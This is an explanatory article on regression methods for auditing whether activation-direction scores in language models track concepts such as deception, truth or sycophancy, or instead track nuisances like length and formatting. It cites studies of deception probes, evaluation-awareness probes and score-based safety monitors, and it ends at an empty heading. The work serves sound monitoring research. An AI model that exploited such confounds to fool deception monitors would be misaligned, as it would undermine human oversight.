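# Regression diagnostics for nuisance variables in activation-direction scores

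## Direction scores, nuisance variables and the regression that audits them

A direction score is a number that expresses how strongly a language model's internal state points towards a concept, such as deception, truth or sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear). Researchers compute the score from a vector, which they compute from example texts. If those texts also differ in other ways, such as length, tone or use of bullet points, those differences can affect the score. A *nuisance audit* is a regression analysis of how far direction scores reflect measured properties like these, called *nuisance covariates*, rather than the concept. The statistical methods are much older than language models, but the outcome variable is unusual because researchers construct it from texts they chose.

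### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At every layer, each token has an *activation*, a list of numbers that later layers take as input. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) studied emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. Most work on directions uses the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared channel to which each layer adds its output.

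To get a concept direction, a researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, records an activation for each, averages within the two groups and subtracts:

*d* = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements on fixed templates, such as one that places a city in a country, and took the activation over the punctuation mark that closes the sentence. The score of a new text is the dot product of its activation *a* with *d*. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

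*S* = *d* · *a* = *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*a*ₙ

This score is a projection that measures how far the activation extends along *d*. Many researchers first rescale *d* to length one, which changes only the score's units. A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns its weights from labelled activations. It also projects each activation onto a fixed vector before applying a threshold, so evidence about linear probes is relevant to direction scores too.

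Methods for computing a direction differ in what they contrast. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that are identical except for the final answer letter. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and the direction comes from the difference between the two sets of answers. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions from the mean for each one.

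The raw size of a score is a poor basis for comparing models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared models of the Qwen3 family and found that the length of the raw direction, as a fraction of the length of a typical activation, ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 with no clear relation to model size. Correlations and shares of variance do not depend on units, which is one reason to use them in an audit.

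### How length, tone and layout get in

Some contrasts are tightly controlled. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses text pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which have the same length and layout and differ in one word. Other contrasts are looser. In one example pair from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the formal prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the informal prompt asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts differ in genre and audience as well as formality.

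A little algebra shows what follows. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a concept part and a length part, *a* = *cu* + *lv*, where *u* and *v* are fixed vectors and the numbers *c* and *l* give the amount of concept and of length in the text. Write Δ*c* and Δ*l* for the differences between the two groups' averages. The difference of means is then *d* = Δ*c* *u* + Δ*l* *v*, and in the score *d* · *a* the length of the text has the weight

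Δ*l* (*v* · *v*) + Δ*c* (*u* · *v*)

The Δ*l* term is zero when the two groups have the same average length. The Δ*c* term remains unless the model's vectors for concept and length are orthogonal. Matching the lengths of the contrasting texts therefore removes one source of the problem but may leave the other. Real activations are surely more complicated than a sum of two parts, but the argument requires only that length has some roughly linear effect on them.

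A score that gives length no weight could still correlate with length if texts that express the concept tend to be long. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a rank correlation of .178 between response length and sycophancy rating over 1,200 responses. The correlation was .548 for prompts that appeal to authority. For prompts that seek praise, it was −.163, because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. Judges may rate longer responses as more sycophantic, or flattery may take more words; the data cannot separate these explanations. In either case, the sycophancy label correlates with length, so any score that tracks the label will too.

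A probe can respond to a prompt's format rather than the concept it was trained to detect. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell test questions from ordinary user prompts. The test questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts 113, so Devbunova first matched the two length distributions. The probe then separated the groups almost perfectly. But when Devbunova reformatted user prompts to look like benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. Once the training data contained both formats in both contexts, the error on the reformatted prompts fell to 7.2%. The result covers only one model and one concept, but it is stronger evidence than a correlation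 because Devbunova changed the format while keeping the content the same.

A nuisance variable need not be visible in the text. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of plain statements about cities correlated at .85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them, but at −.63 for negated versions of the same statements. A direction built on the plain statements alone could as easily represent plausibility as truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth and deception on data in which truth conflicted with a concept that usually accompanies it, such as likelihood or compliance with instructions. Every probe failed at least one of three tests.

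### Six surface features and TruthfulQA

The labels of a well-known dataset can carry nuisances before any model enters the picture. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its current form pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, took all 790 pairs and computed six features from each answer, without the question:

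- the number of negation words
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedges such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average token length
- the type-token measure, which reflects how varied the vocabulary is

A logistic regression on these six features distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold, so the classifier was never tested on one answer after training on the other.

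Most of the predictive power came from the two negation features, and without them the AUC dropped to 0.592. The word "no" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is not wholly an artefact, since the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. In other datasets the leak is cruder. The invented answers in HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, average 11.2 words against 2.3 for the accurate ones, and the same six features reach an AUC of 0.973.

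Activations reflect such cues, so the cues can affect direction scores. Namjoo and colleagues used TruthfulQA to train a truth classifier on the fixed internal representations of each of nine language and embedding models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true answer was a bare assertion. The classifier on Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly in 26.7% of pairs, far below chance. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% when it was trained on a subset of 476 pairs without the worst surface cues, compared with an average of 24.2% for random subsets of the same size. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly and four did not, so models evidently differ in how much a classifier relies on surface form.

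### The usual covariates

Researchers can match texts in advance on the properties they worry about. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trimmed their datasets until sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations had the same mean token length. They also controlled topic, phrasing and number of turns, but still expected subtle differences to remain. A regression audit instead leaves the texts unchanged and measures the properties.

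| Covariate | Usual measure | A choice that changes the number |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Token count from the model's own tokenizer | Reply alone or whole conversation; raw count or logarithm |
| Sentiment | Tone rating from a classifier or a language model | One number, or a separate 0/1 variable for each class |
| Lists | Lines that open with a bullet or a number | Count of items or count of lists |
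| Headings and bold | Markdown marks, the typed symbols that produce them | Separate counts or one formatting total |
| Punctuation | Count of punctuation characters | Per text or per 100 tokens |

Much of this practice comes from ranking chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers and may favor one for its style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added token length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists to the regression that produces the ranking, and found that length was the dominant style factor. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. For texts scored one at a time, the logarithm of the token count serves a similar purpose.

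Measuring sentiment takes more judgement. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a Gemini model to sort replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It instructed the model to ignore subject matter and rate only tone, and it counted emojis separately. A calm account of a disaster is neutral on this scale, though a method that adds up the emotional values of single words would probably score it as negative. Any sentiment rating is a noisy covariate, so adjusting for it removes only part of sentiment's effect.

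Longer texts tend to contain more commas and bullet points, so raw counts partly reflect length. Rates per 100 tokens depend less on length, but they are unstable in very short texts.

### Least squares, R-squared and residuals

With the covariates in hand, the analyst writes the score as a weighted sum:

*S* = *b*₀ + *b*_C *C* + *b*_L *L* + *b*_F *F* + *e*

Here *C* is the *concept label*, which records how strongly a text expresses the concept. It may come from people, another model or the design of the texts, and it may be graded or binary (0 or 1). *L* is length, *F* is formatting, and other covariates would add more terms. *Ordinary least squares* finds the weights *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The weight *b*_C is then the expected change in the score when the label rises by one unit and the listed covariates stay fixed. The error *e* for a text is its *residual*,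 the part of its score that the predictors do not account for. One can compute residuals for any variable this way, such as the concept label after regressing it on length.

*R-squared* is the share of the variance in the score that the regression explains. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean, with both sums taken over all texts. It ranges from 0 to 1, and with a single predictor it is the square of the ordinary correlation between that predictor and the score.

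R-squared depends on the collection of texts as well as on the score, which makes it easy to misread, as an experiment on social bias shows. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a score based on projections, with negative values set to zero and the rest squared. A model was given sixty questions under four prompts, which produced 220 answers labelled fair or unfair. The choice of prompt explained .635 of the variance in the score, length .433 and the fairness label .273. These shares add up to 1.34 because the three variables are correlated, and the prompts largely determined how long the answers were. Over all the answers, the score had a rank correlation of −.758 with length. Within single prompts, the correlation ranged from −.679 to +.224, and for the prompt that asked for one short sentence, length explained 1% of the variance. The 1% figure is weak evidence, since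 answers of about ten tokens can vary little in length, but the change of sign between prompts is hard to reconcile with a score that simply measures length.

Throughout, the direction score is the outcome, and the concept label and the nuisances are predictors, because a nuisance audit is meant to find what affects the score. A 0/1 label can also be a predictor in least squares without any change of method. The TruthfulQA audit instead predicted the label from surface features, because Namjoo and colleagues wanted to know what those features reveal about the labels.

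### What an audit can ask

A safety team that wants to use a deception score as an alarm needs to know whether the score still tracks deception among texts of similar length, tone and layout. A common measure is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after regressing the covariates out of both. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead controlled for whether answers were correct, to test whether a model's confidence score merely tracked their length. For a Llama model, this control shrank the correlation with length from −.16 to −.02 on one set of questions, but on another set about −.18 remained.

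Someone who wants to interpret the score, or compare its average between two sets of texts, needs to know how much of it comes from nuisance variables. A score can track the concept even when much of its variation comes from formatting. In *Rift* (2026), a study of lies in a small Qwen model, the prompts that called for lies were longer than the honest ones. Padding the honest prompts to the same length with filler tokens raised their average on the study's measure (a property of the whole matrix of activations, not a projection) from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. The order within all 20 pairs stayed the same. Length therefore explained only part of the gap. Whether deception explains the rest is less certain, because role-play instructions differ from plain questions in more than length.

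A researcher about to rebuild the direction on better texts will want to know which nuisance variable matters most, so they can match on it first. This is often the hardest question to answer because nuisance variables tend to occur together. For example, long answers tend to have headings, so a regression may have very few long texts without headings, or short texts with them, to separate the two effects.

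### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented, so that every later calculation has a known answer. Take a large collection of chatbot replies. *S* is a direction score, *C* a graded concept label, *L* the length in tokens and *F* a count of formatting marks. All four have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlations are exact:

| | *S* | *C* | *L* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
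| *S* (score) | 1 | .60 | .50 | .45 |
| *C* (concept) | .60 | 1 | .40 | .35 |
| *L* (length) | .50 | .40 | 1 | .80 |
| *F* (formatting) | .45 | .35 | .80 | 1 |

The score correlates more strongly with the label than with any other variable, which would look encouraging on its own, but it also correlates with length and formatting. The label correlates with both too, to a degree that is plausible compared with the sycophancy ratings in *The Granularity Gap*. Length and formatting correlate strongly with each other, as expected of raw counts.

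Regress *S* on length alone and the prediction is .50*L*. A reply two standard deviations longer than average has a predicted score of 1.0, and if its actual score is 1.4, its residual is 0.4. R-squared is .50², or .25. The same calculation gives .36 for the concept label alone and .20 for formatting alone, and the three figures add up to .81. Yet least squares with all three predictors gives

*S* = .47*C* + .23*L* + .10*F* + *e*

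with an R-squared of only .44. The weight on length has fallen by more than half, from .50 to .23, because formatting and the concept label now account for some of what length explained when it stood alone. The single-predictor figures count that common variance more than once.

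## Raw, partial and semipartial correlation

In the constructed example, the score and the concept label correlate at .60. Length correlates with the score at .50 and with the label at .40. If the direction responded only to length and the rest of the score were unrelated noise, the score would still correlate with the label at .50 × .40, or .20. Partial and semipartial correlation both subtract this .20 from the .60, then divide the remaining .40 by different quantities.

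### The three formulas

The *raw correlation* is the ordinary one, the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. To get the *partial correlation* given length, regress the score on length and keep the residuals, do the same for the label, and correlate the two sets of residuals. With standardized variables the residuals are

*e*_S = *S* − *r*_SL *L*  and  *e*_C = *C* − *r*_CL *L*

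Their covariance is *r*_SC − *r*_SL *r*_CL, and their variances are 1 − *r*_SL² and 1 − *r*_CL². The partial correlation is therefore

*r*_SC·L = (*r*_SC − *r*_SL *r*_CL) / (√(1 − *r*_SL²) √(1 − *r*_CL²))

In the example this is .40 / (.866 × .917), or .50. The *semipartial correlation* removes length from the label and leaves the score as it was, so only one of the square roots stays in the denominator:

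*r*_S(C·L) = (*r*_SC − *r*_SL *r*_CL) / √(1 − *r*_CL²)

This gives .40 / .917, or .44, and its square is .19.

With more covariates, the analyst regresses on all of them at once. Adding formatting to length leaves both results at .50 and .19 after rounding, because formatting tells little about the score that length does not. *R*-squared then offers a shorter route, which *Bayesian estimation of explained variance in ANOVA designs* sets out for any group of predictors:

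squared semipartial = R²(label and covariates) − R²(covariates alone)

squared partial = squared semipartial / (1 − R²(covariates alone))

For length, the squared semipartial correlation is .44 − .25 = .19, and the squared partial correlation is .19 / .75 = .25, the square of .50. Readers can often calculate the squared semipartial from a published regression table. *Built structures influence patterns of energy demand and CO2 emissions across countries*, a study of national energy use, computes it as *t*²(1 − R²) / (*n* − *k*), where *t* is the predictor's t-statistic, *n* the number of observations and *k* the number of coefficients.

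A nuisance can also be a category, such as the prompt template. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) used the two-residual recipe to test whether the separation between groups of activations correlates with steerability, meaning how readily one can push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Each observation was one dataset at one layer, and the covariates were 0/1 indicators for the layer or the dataset. Regressing on such indicators is equivalent to subtracting each group's mean. For a rank (Spearman) version, the study replaced the variables with their ranks before running the regressions. If the correlation with length changes sign from prompt to prompt, as it did for Alam's bias score, a partial correlation given the prompt hides the change by combining the opposing values into one number.

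### Which question each number answers

| Quantity | Example | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation of score and label | .60 | How well does the score track the label across texts as they come? |
| Partial correlation, length removed from both | .50 | Does the score still track the label among texts of similar length? |
| Squared semipartial, length removed from the label | .19 | What share of the score's total variance can only the label explain? |
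| Semipartial, length removed from the score | .46 | How well would a length-corrected score track the original labels? |
| Partial correlation of score and length, given the label | .35 | Does the score follow length among texts with the same label? |

The raw correlation of .60 is the right measure of a monitor's performance if the monitor will run on the same mix of texts, with the same link between length and deception. In that case, any help it gets from length is real. The figure becomes unreliable when the mix changes, as it usually will for a deployed monitor.

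If the variables are jointly normal, the partial correlation matches the correlation among texts within a narrow band of lengths. Otherwise, it is a kind of average over bands, which nonlinear effects can distort.

Partial correlation can also be high when the concept contributes little to the score. Suppose formatting and length explain 90% of a score's variance and the concept label explains another 5 percentage points. The squared partial correlation is .05 / .10, so the partial correlation is .71. The squared semipartial correlation is .05, which is the more useful figure for describing what makes up the score. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes for a large study of adolescent brains, recommend the semipartial correlation because it relates a predictor's unique contribution to the total variation of the outcome.

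The last row of the table swaps the roles of label and nuisance, so the label becomes the control. *The First Token Knows* does the same, controlling for whether the answer was correct. For a Mistral model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, this adjustment changed the correlation between confidence and answer length from −.13 to −.03. Even before adjustment, length accounted for at most 6.5% of the variance in confidence for any model and dataset. Length is a bigger problem in the constructed example, where a correlation of .35 remains after adjustment for the label.

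A paper may use "partial" in a nonstandard sense. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) scored people's descriptions of their mood by projecting text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) onto a difference-of-means axis. The scores correlated with clinical questionnaires at up to .87 for depression. Their tables also report *r*_partial, which is the raw correlation divided by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. This correction for measurement error can only raise the figure and does not adjust for any covariate.

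### Why two sets of residuals give the regression weight

The coefficient on the label in a multiple regression equals the slope from regressing the score's residuals on the label's residuals. Econometricians call this the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, after papers of 1933 and 1963, though *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces it in statistics to Yule in 1907. The proof takes a few lines. Start from the full regression,

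*S* = *b*_C *C* + *b*_L *L* + *e*

and replace every term by its residual after regression on length. The length term vanishes. The error *e* stays as it is, because least squares makes it uncorrelated with every predictor, including length. That leaves

*e*_S = *b*_C *e*_C + *e*

Since *e* is uncorrelated with both *C* and *L*, it is also uncorrelated with *e*_C, which is a linear combination of them. So *b*_C is the least-squares slope of *e*_S on *e*_C. In the example, this slope is .40 / .84, or .48. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of *e*_C and dividing by that of *e*_S gives the partial correlation of .50.

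The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that the analyst must residualize the predictor to get the multiple regression coefficient, while residualizing the outcome is optional. Regressing the raw score on *e*_C still gives .48. Many people instead "correct" the score for length and regress the result on the raw label, which gives .40. That slope corresponds to the .46 in the table. It is a legitimate measure of how the corrected score relates to uncorrected labels, but it is not the coefficient from the multiple regression.

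Software given only the residuals also doesn't account for the number of covariates already fitted, so the standard errors it reports are too small. With 60 texts and ten covariates, they are too small by about 10%.

None of this requires an assumption about how the data arose. The theorem is linear algebra and holds for any table of numbers in which no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. For the same reason, "holding length fixed" describes a calculation and does not mean that anyone lengthened or shortened a reply.

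### Adjusting activations or adjusting the score

For a fixed direction, adjusting the final score for length gives the same result for every text as removing length from the activations before projecting, so adjusting only the score is not a more superficial correction.

To see why, take the *j*-th coordinate of the activation and regress it on length:

*a*_j = *α*_j + *β*_j *L* + *e*_j

Multiply each of these equations by the direction's entry *d*_j and add them up. The left side becomes the score:

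*S* = Σ *d*_j *α*_j + (Σ *d*_j *β*_j) *L* + Σ *d*_j *e*_j

Every *e*_j has mean zero and is uncorrelated with length, so the last sum, Σ *d*_j *e*_j, is too. Least squares gives the only split of a variable into a constant, a multiple of length and a mean-zero remainder uncorrelated with length. Hence Σ *d*_j *β*_j is the slope of the score on length, and Σ *d*_j *e*_j, the projection of the residual activation, is the residual of the score. If a direction had just two entries, 2 and 1, and the coordinates had slopes of .3 and −.1, the score's slope would be 2(.3) + 1(−.1) = .50, as in the constructed example.

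If *A* holds one activation per row and *M* is the matrix that turns a column into its residuals, the identity is (*MA*)*d* = *M*(*Ad*). It holds for any number of covariates. For Gemma 2 27B, regressing the score once replaces 4,608 separate regressions, one for each activation coordinate. The identity requires the same texts, covariates and linear fit throughout. It fails if the analyst tunes a separate penalty for each coordinate, or if the score is a cosine similarity, which divides by each activation's length and so is not a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates.

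It also breaks once someone computes a new direction from the residual activations. Suppose the two groups of texts differ in average length by Δ*l*, and collect the slopes *β*_j in a vector *β*. The difference of means between the residual activations is then

*d*′ = *d* − Δ*l* *β*

The new direction *d*′ equals the old direction *d* only if the groups have the same average length or the activations do not vary with length. Otherwise the auditor is testing *d*′, while the score in use still comes from *d*.

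The difference can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example, an activation is *cu* + *lv*, a concept part plus a length part. If *u* and *v* are orthogonal, a direction along *v* gives a score that depends only on length, and regressing length out of that score leaves zero for every text. Regressing length out of the activations removes the *v* part and leaves residuals along *u*, so a direction refitted to them will point along *u* and track the concept very well. The refit shows that the model's activations contain the concept, but the score being audited is still worthless.

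*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a refit of this type for a difference-of-means probe for specious methodology, computed at layer 8 of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. A classifier using only length had an AUC of 0.94 in one subject domain, where the templates differed in length, and 0.49 in another. The study regressed sequence length on the activations, projected out the direction given by the regression weights, and recomputed the probe. The mean AUC across domains fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The activations therefore hold a good deal of information about methodology beyond that length direction, but the drop of 0.13 does not measure how much the original probe relied on length. Other combinations of coordinates can also still correlate with length after this projection, whereas regressing each coordinate on length guarantees residuals uncorrelated with it.

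### Cleaning the direction

A third option leaves the activations alone and edits the direction. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), whose work on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 Hollowell replicated, found that features unrelated to emotion could influence activation along their raw difference-of-means vectors. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of its activations, which are the orthogonal directions along which those activations vary most. They kept as many components as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and subtracted from each emotion vector its part along each of them:

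*d*_clean = *d* − Σ (*d* · *p*_k) *p*_k

where each *p*_k is a component of length one. The reasoning is that whatever varies in neutral text cannot be emotion.

The original transcripts were not public, so Hollowell had Claude write 500 neutral dialogues from the published prompt and applied the same 50% rule to Gemma 2 27B. The projection removed 18% of the variance in the raw emotion vectors. Hollowell's cleaned vectors can be checked against human ratings, which exist for 45 of the emotions. Across the main axes of the 171 vectors, cleaning raised the first axis's correlation with rated pleasantness from .681 to .720 and the second axis's correlation with rated arousal from .619 to .668. These gains are modest relative to the bootstrap interval around the .720, which runs from .54 to .85. Cleaning also does not reliably improve a direction. In the static token embeddings, before any layer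 has run, it raised the pleasantness correlation from .378 to .479 but lowered the arousal correlation from .282 to .179.

Cleaning the vectors also did not remove all surface effects. On a large body of ordinary text, the cleaned vectors had their highest activations on numerals, punctuation, whitespace or function words 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for random directions.

Unlike regression, cleaning can remove nuisances that nobody has listed or measured. But it also removes any part of the concept that lies along the neutral components, and it misses any nuisance that varies little in neutral text.

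The two methods also remove different things. In the model *cu* + *lv*, neutral texts vary only in length, so the leading component is *v* and the cleaned direction gives length no weight. The cleaned score can still correlate with length wherever the concept does. A regression residual has zero correlation with length in the audited texts by construction, but removing that correlation may also remove some of the concept signal. A cleaned score therefore still needs an audit, though a remaining correlation with length would not prove that the cleaning failed.

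### When adjustment makes the correlation rise

Adjusting for a nuisance variable usually shrinks a correlation, but it can also enlarge it. Suppose score and label correlate at .40, and a nuisance *V* correlates at zero with the score and .50 with the label. The numerator of the partial correlation stays at .40, because the product subtracted from it is zero. The denominator falls to √.75, or .87, so the partial correlation is .46. R-squared also rises, from .16 with the label alone to .21 with both predictors, although *V* by itself explains none of the variance in the score. Statisticians call this *suppression*. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) defines the classical case as one in which a covariate unrelated to the outcome improves the fit.

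At least two quite different situations produce these numbers. Let *V* be length. Perhaps the raters who supplied the labels gave long texts higher marks regardless of content, and the direction ignores length. Adjustment then strips the raters' bias out of the label, and .46 is the better estimate of how well the score tracks the concept. Alternatively, the labels may be sound and texts that express the concept may really be longer, while the direction gives length a negative weight, as it could if its training examples of the concept happened to be short. The regression is

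*S* = .53*C* − .27*V* + *e*

and the negative weight exactly cancels the positive correlation that length would otherwise have with the score. Here the raw correlation of zero between score and length is falsely reassuring.

An analyst cannot distinguish these situations from the three correlations alone, but can do so by padding the texts with neutral filler and checking whether the score falls. Without this experiment, a rise in the correlation is most informative if the analyst had a reason to expect it in advance, such as a known length bias in the judge that produced the labels.

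A partial correlation that is higher than the raw correlation is suspect if someone found it after trying many covariates, or if the covariate nearly duplicates the label. Suppose the score correlates with the label at only .10, and the covariate *V* correlates with the label at .95. The partial correlation is .32 if *V* is uncorrelated with the score, but .63 if *V* correlates with the score at −.10. With 100 texts, chance can easily shift the correlation between *V* and the score by that much.

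An empathy experiment in *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) illustrates how fragile such a rise can be. After researchers ablated an empathy-related direction in a Gemma model, removing it from the activations, replies became about 34 words shorter and an automatic classifier rated them as less empathetic. Because the ratings fell slightly with length, by about 0.003 per word, the shortening raised them by roughly 0.10 and hid part of the drop. Adjusting for length alone increased the drop to 0.292, and adding an indicator for each prompt brought it back to 0.193. The slope of 0.003 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the larger figure deserves little weight. Length is also a questionable variable to adjust for here, because the ablation itself changed it.

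Regression weights can behave more strangely than the label's partial correlations suggest. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019), which corrects parts of the 2008 paper, gives an example in which two predictors correlate with the outcome at .44 and −.20 and with each other at .60. Their weights in a joint regression are .88 and −.73. A weight can also have the opposite sign from its predictor's correlation with the outcome. When all the correlations are positive, this happens if the correlation between the two predictors exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the outcome, the smaller divided by the larger. For formatting and length in the constructed example, that ratio is .45 / .50, or .90, and their correlation is .80, so both weights stay positive. If their correlation were .95, a regression on the two would give formatting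 a weight of −.26. An auditor could easily misread that as evidence that bullet points lower the score, although formatted replies score higher.

### Counting propositions or counting words

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, November 2026) shows how far a raw correlation can mislead when length is a strong cue. The study tests whether one can predict how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, a sentence contains. It uses 6,093 English Wikipedia sentences that human annotators divided into propositions, about four per sentence on average. The probes are ridge regressions (least squares with a penalty on large weights) trained on the embeddings of 5,062 sentences. Each probe is a fixed weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so it has the same form as a direction score. The study compares the probes with the token count and two rule-based counters: CPIDR, which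 counts ideas from parts of speech, and a count of predicates. The results below are for 539 test sentences.

| Predictor | Raw rank correlation with human count | Partial, given token count | Correct order in equal-length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | .810 | −.042 | undefined |
| CPIDR | .659 | −.179 | 41.6% |
| Predicate count | .570 | −.064 | 48.3% |
| MiniLM probe | .827 | .490 | 69.8% |
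| Qwen3 0.6B probe | .768 | .399 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 4B probe | .789 | .455 | 71.0% |

Token count has a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes, and it also exceeds the .735 agreement between pairs of annotators. Adjusting for token count reduces its own correlation to about zero, while the probes still correlate at .40 to .49, with bootstrap intervals well above zero.

The token count's correlation had to fall, because adjusting a variable for itself leaves no variation, and the −.042 is best read as a by-product of the calculation. The rule-based counters are the real test because they could have carried information beyond length, but they did not.

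The last column reports a check that needs no regression. Li and colleagues took all 2,341 pairs of test sentences that had the same number of tokens but different human counts, and measured how often each predictor ordered the pair correctly. Guessing would get 50% right. Because both sentences in a pair are the same length, length cannot help order them, even if its effect is nonlinear and a linear adjustment would remove only part of it. The three probes ordered 67% to 71% of pairs correctly. The intervals around these percentages are probably too narrow, because one sentence can appear in many pairs and the bootstrap resampled pairs as if they were independent. Still, all three probes are far above 50%, and the two checks agree, so a leftover length effect is unlikely to explain the results.

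Li and colleagues retracted their earlier pilot, which gave a partial correlation of .14 for an older encoder and .58 for a modern one. The pilot had 48 sentences, far fewer than the embeddings have dimensions, and it rescaled the embeddings using the same sentences it tested the probes on. As a result, the prediction for a held-out sentence nearly reproduced its label. Controlling for length could not expose the error, because the leaked information was the label itself.

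## Splitting explained variance by order of entry

In the constructed example, the concept label alone explains .360 of the variance in the direction score, and length and formatting together explain .257. A regression on all three explains .444, well short of the sum of .617, because the label and the nuisances overlap. *Hierarchical regression* divides up the .444 by adding predictors in blocks and crediting each block with the rise in R-squared when it enters. The analyst chooses the order. (Hierarchical, or multilevel, models for grouped data are a different method with a confusingly similar name.)

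### The same regression in two orders

| Order of entry | Credit to concept | Credit to nuisances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, then length and formatting | .360 | .084 | .444 |
| Length and formatting, then concept | .187 | .257 | .444 |

Both rows end in the same regression, with the same weights and residuals. The order of entry changes only which variable is credited with the variance they share, but this changes the concept's share of the explained variance from 81% to 42%.

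When the concept label enters first, the second step measures how much variance length and formatting explain beyond the label. That figure is .084, and a team deciding whether to rebuild a direction on better texts would want to know it. When length and formatting enter first, they are assigned all the variance they share with the label, so a sceptic would normally prefer this order. The label still adds .187, which is its squared semipartial correlation given both covariates.

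A significance test won't settle which order to use. The usual test divides a block's gain per predictor by the unexplained variance per degree of freedom:

*F* = (gain / *m*) / ((1 − R²) / (*n* − *k* − 1))

Here *m* is the number of predictors in the block, *k* the number in the full regression and *n* the number of texts. With 200 texts, *F* is 66 for the concept entered last and 15 for the nuisances entered last. The 5% thresholds are about 3.9 and 3.0, so each block clearly explains variance that the other does not.

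The order matters even more if the nuisances enter one at a time. The explained variance attributed to formatting is .203 if it enters first and .004 if it enters last. For length, the values are .250 and .018.

Statistical software often reports the same quantities as sums of squares. Dividing these by the total sum of squares gives the gains in R-squared. A *sequential* (Type I) sum of squares is the drop in squared error when a predictor enters in its listed place, and a *unique* (Type III) sum of squares is the drop when it enters last. R's standard `anova` table for a linear model is sequential, so reordering the predictors in the formula changes the table. SPSS defaults to Type III. Sequential gains always add up to the explained total, but the unique gains here add up to .187 + .018 + .004 = .209, less than half of the total of .444.

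### Choosing the order in advance

An analyst who has seen both rows of the table can make the direction look mostly sound or mostly contaminated by choosing which one to report, even if all the calculations are correct. The order of entry and the covariates in the first block therefore belong in the analysis plan, written before anyone looks at the scores.

How the data arose can justify an order of entry. If researchers assigned prompt templates before the model wrote its replies, the replies cannot have influenced the templates, so it makes sense to enter template first. Length is harder to place because the model produces a reply's length and content together. When there is no good reason to choose one order, it is more honest to plan on reporting both.

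Stepwise selection uses the data to set the order of entry, adding whichever predictor raises R-squared the most at each step. In the example, it would enter the label first and credit it with the full .360. If two nuisances correlate with the score at .50 and .45, sampling noise could easily determine which enters first and is credited with most of the variance they explain together. Amado, in *Partitioning Predicted Variance into Constituent Parts*, argues that stepwise methods distort the division of variance, and recommends commonality analysis because it considers every order and requires no prior ranking of the predictors.

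### Unique and shared parts

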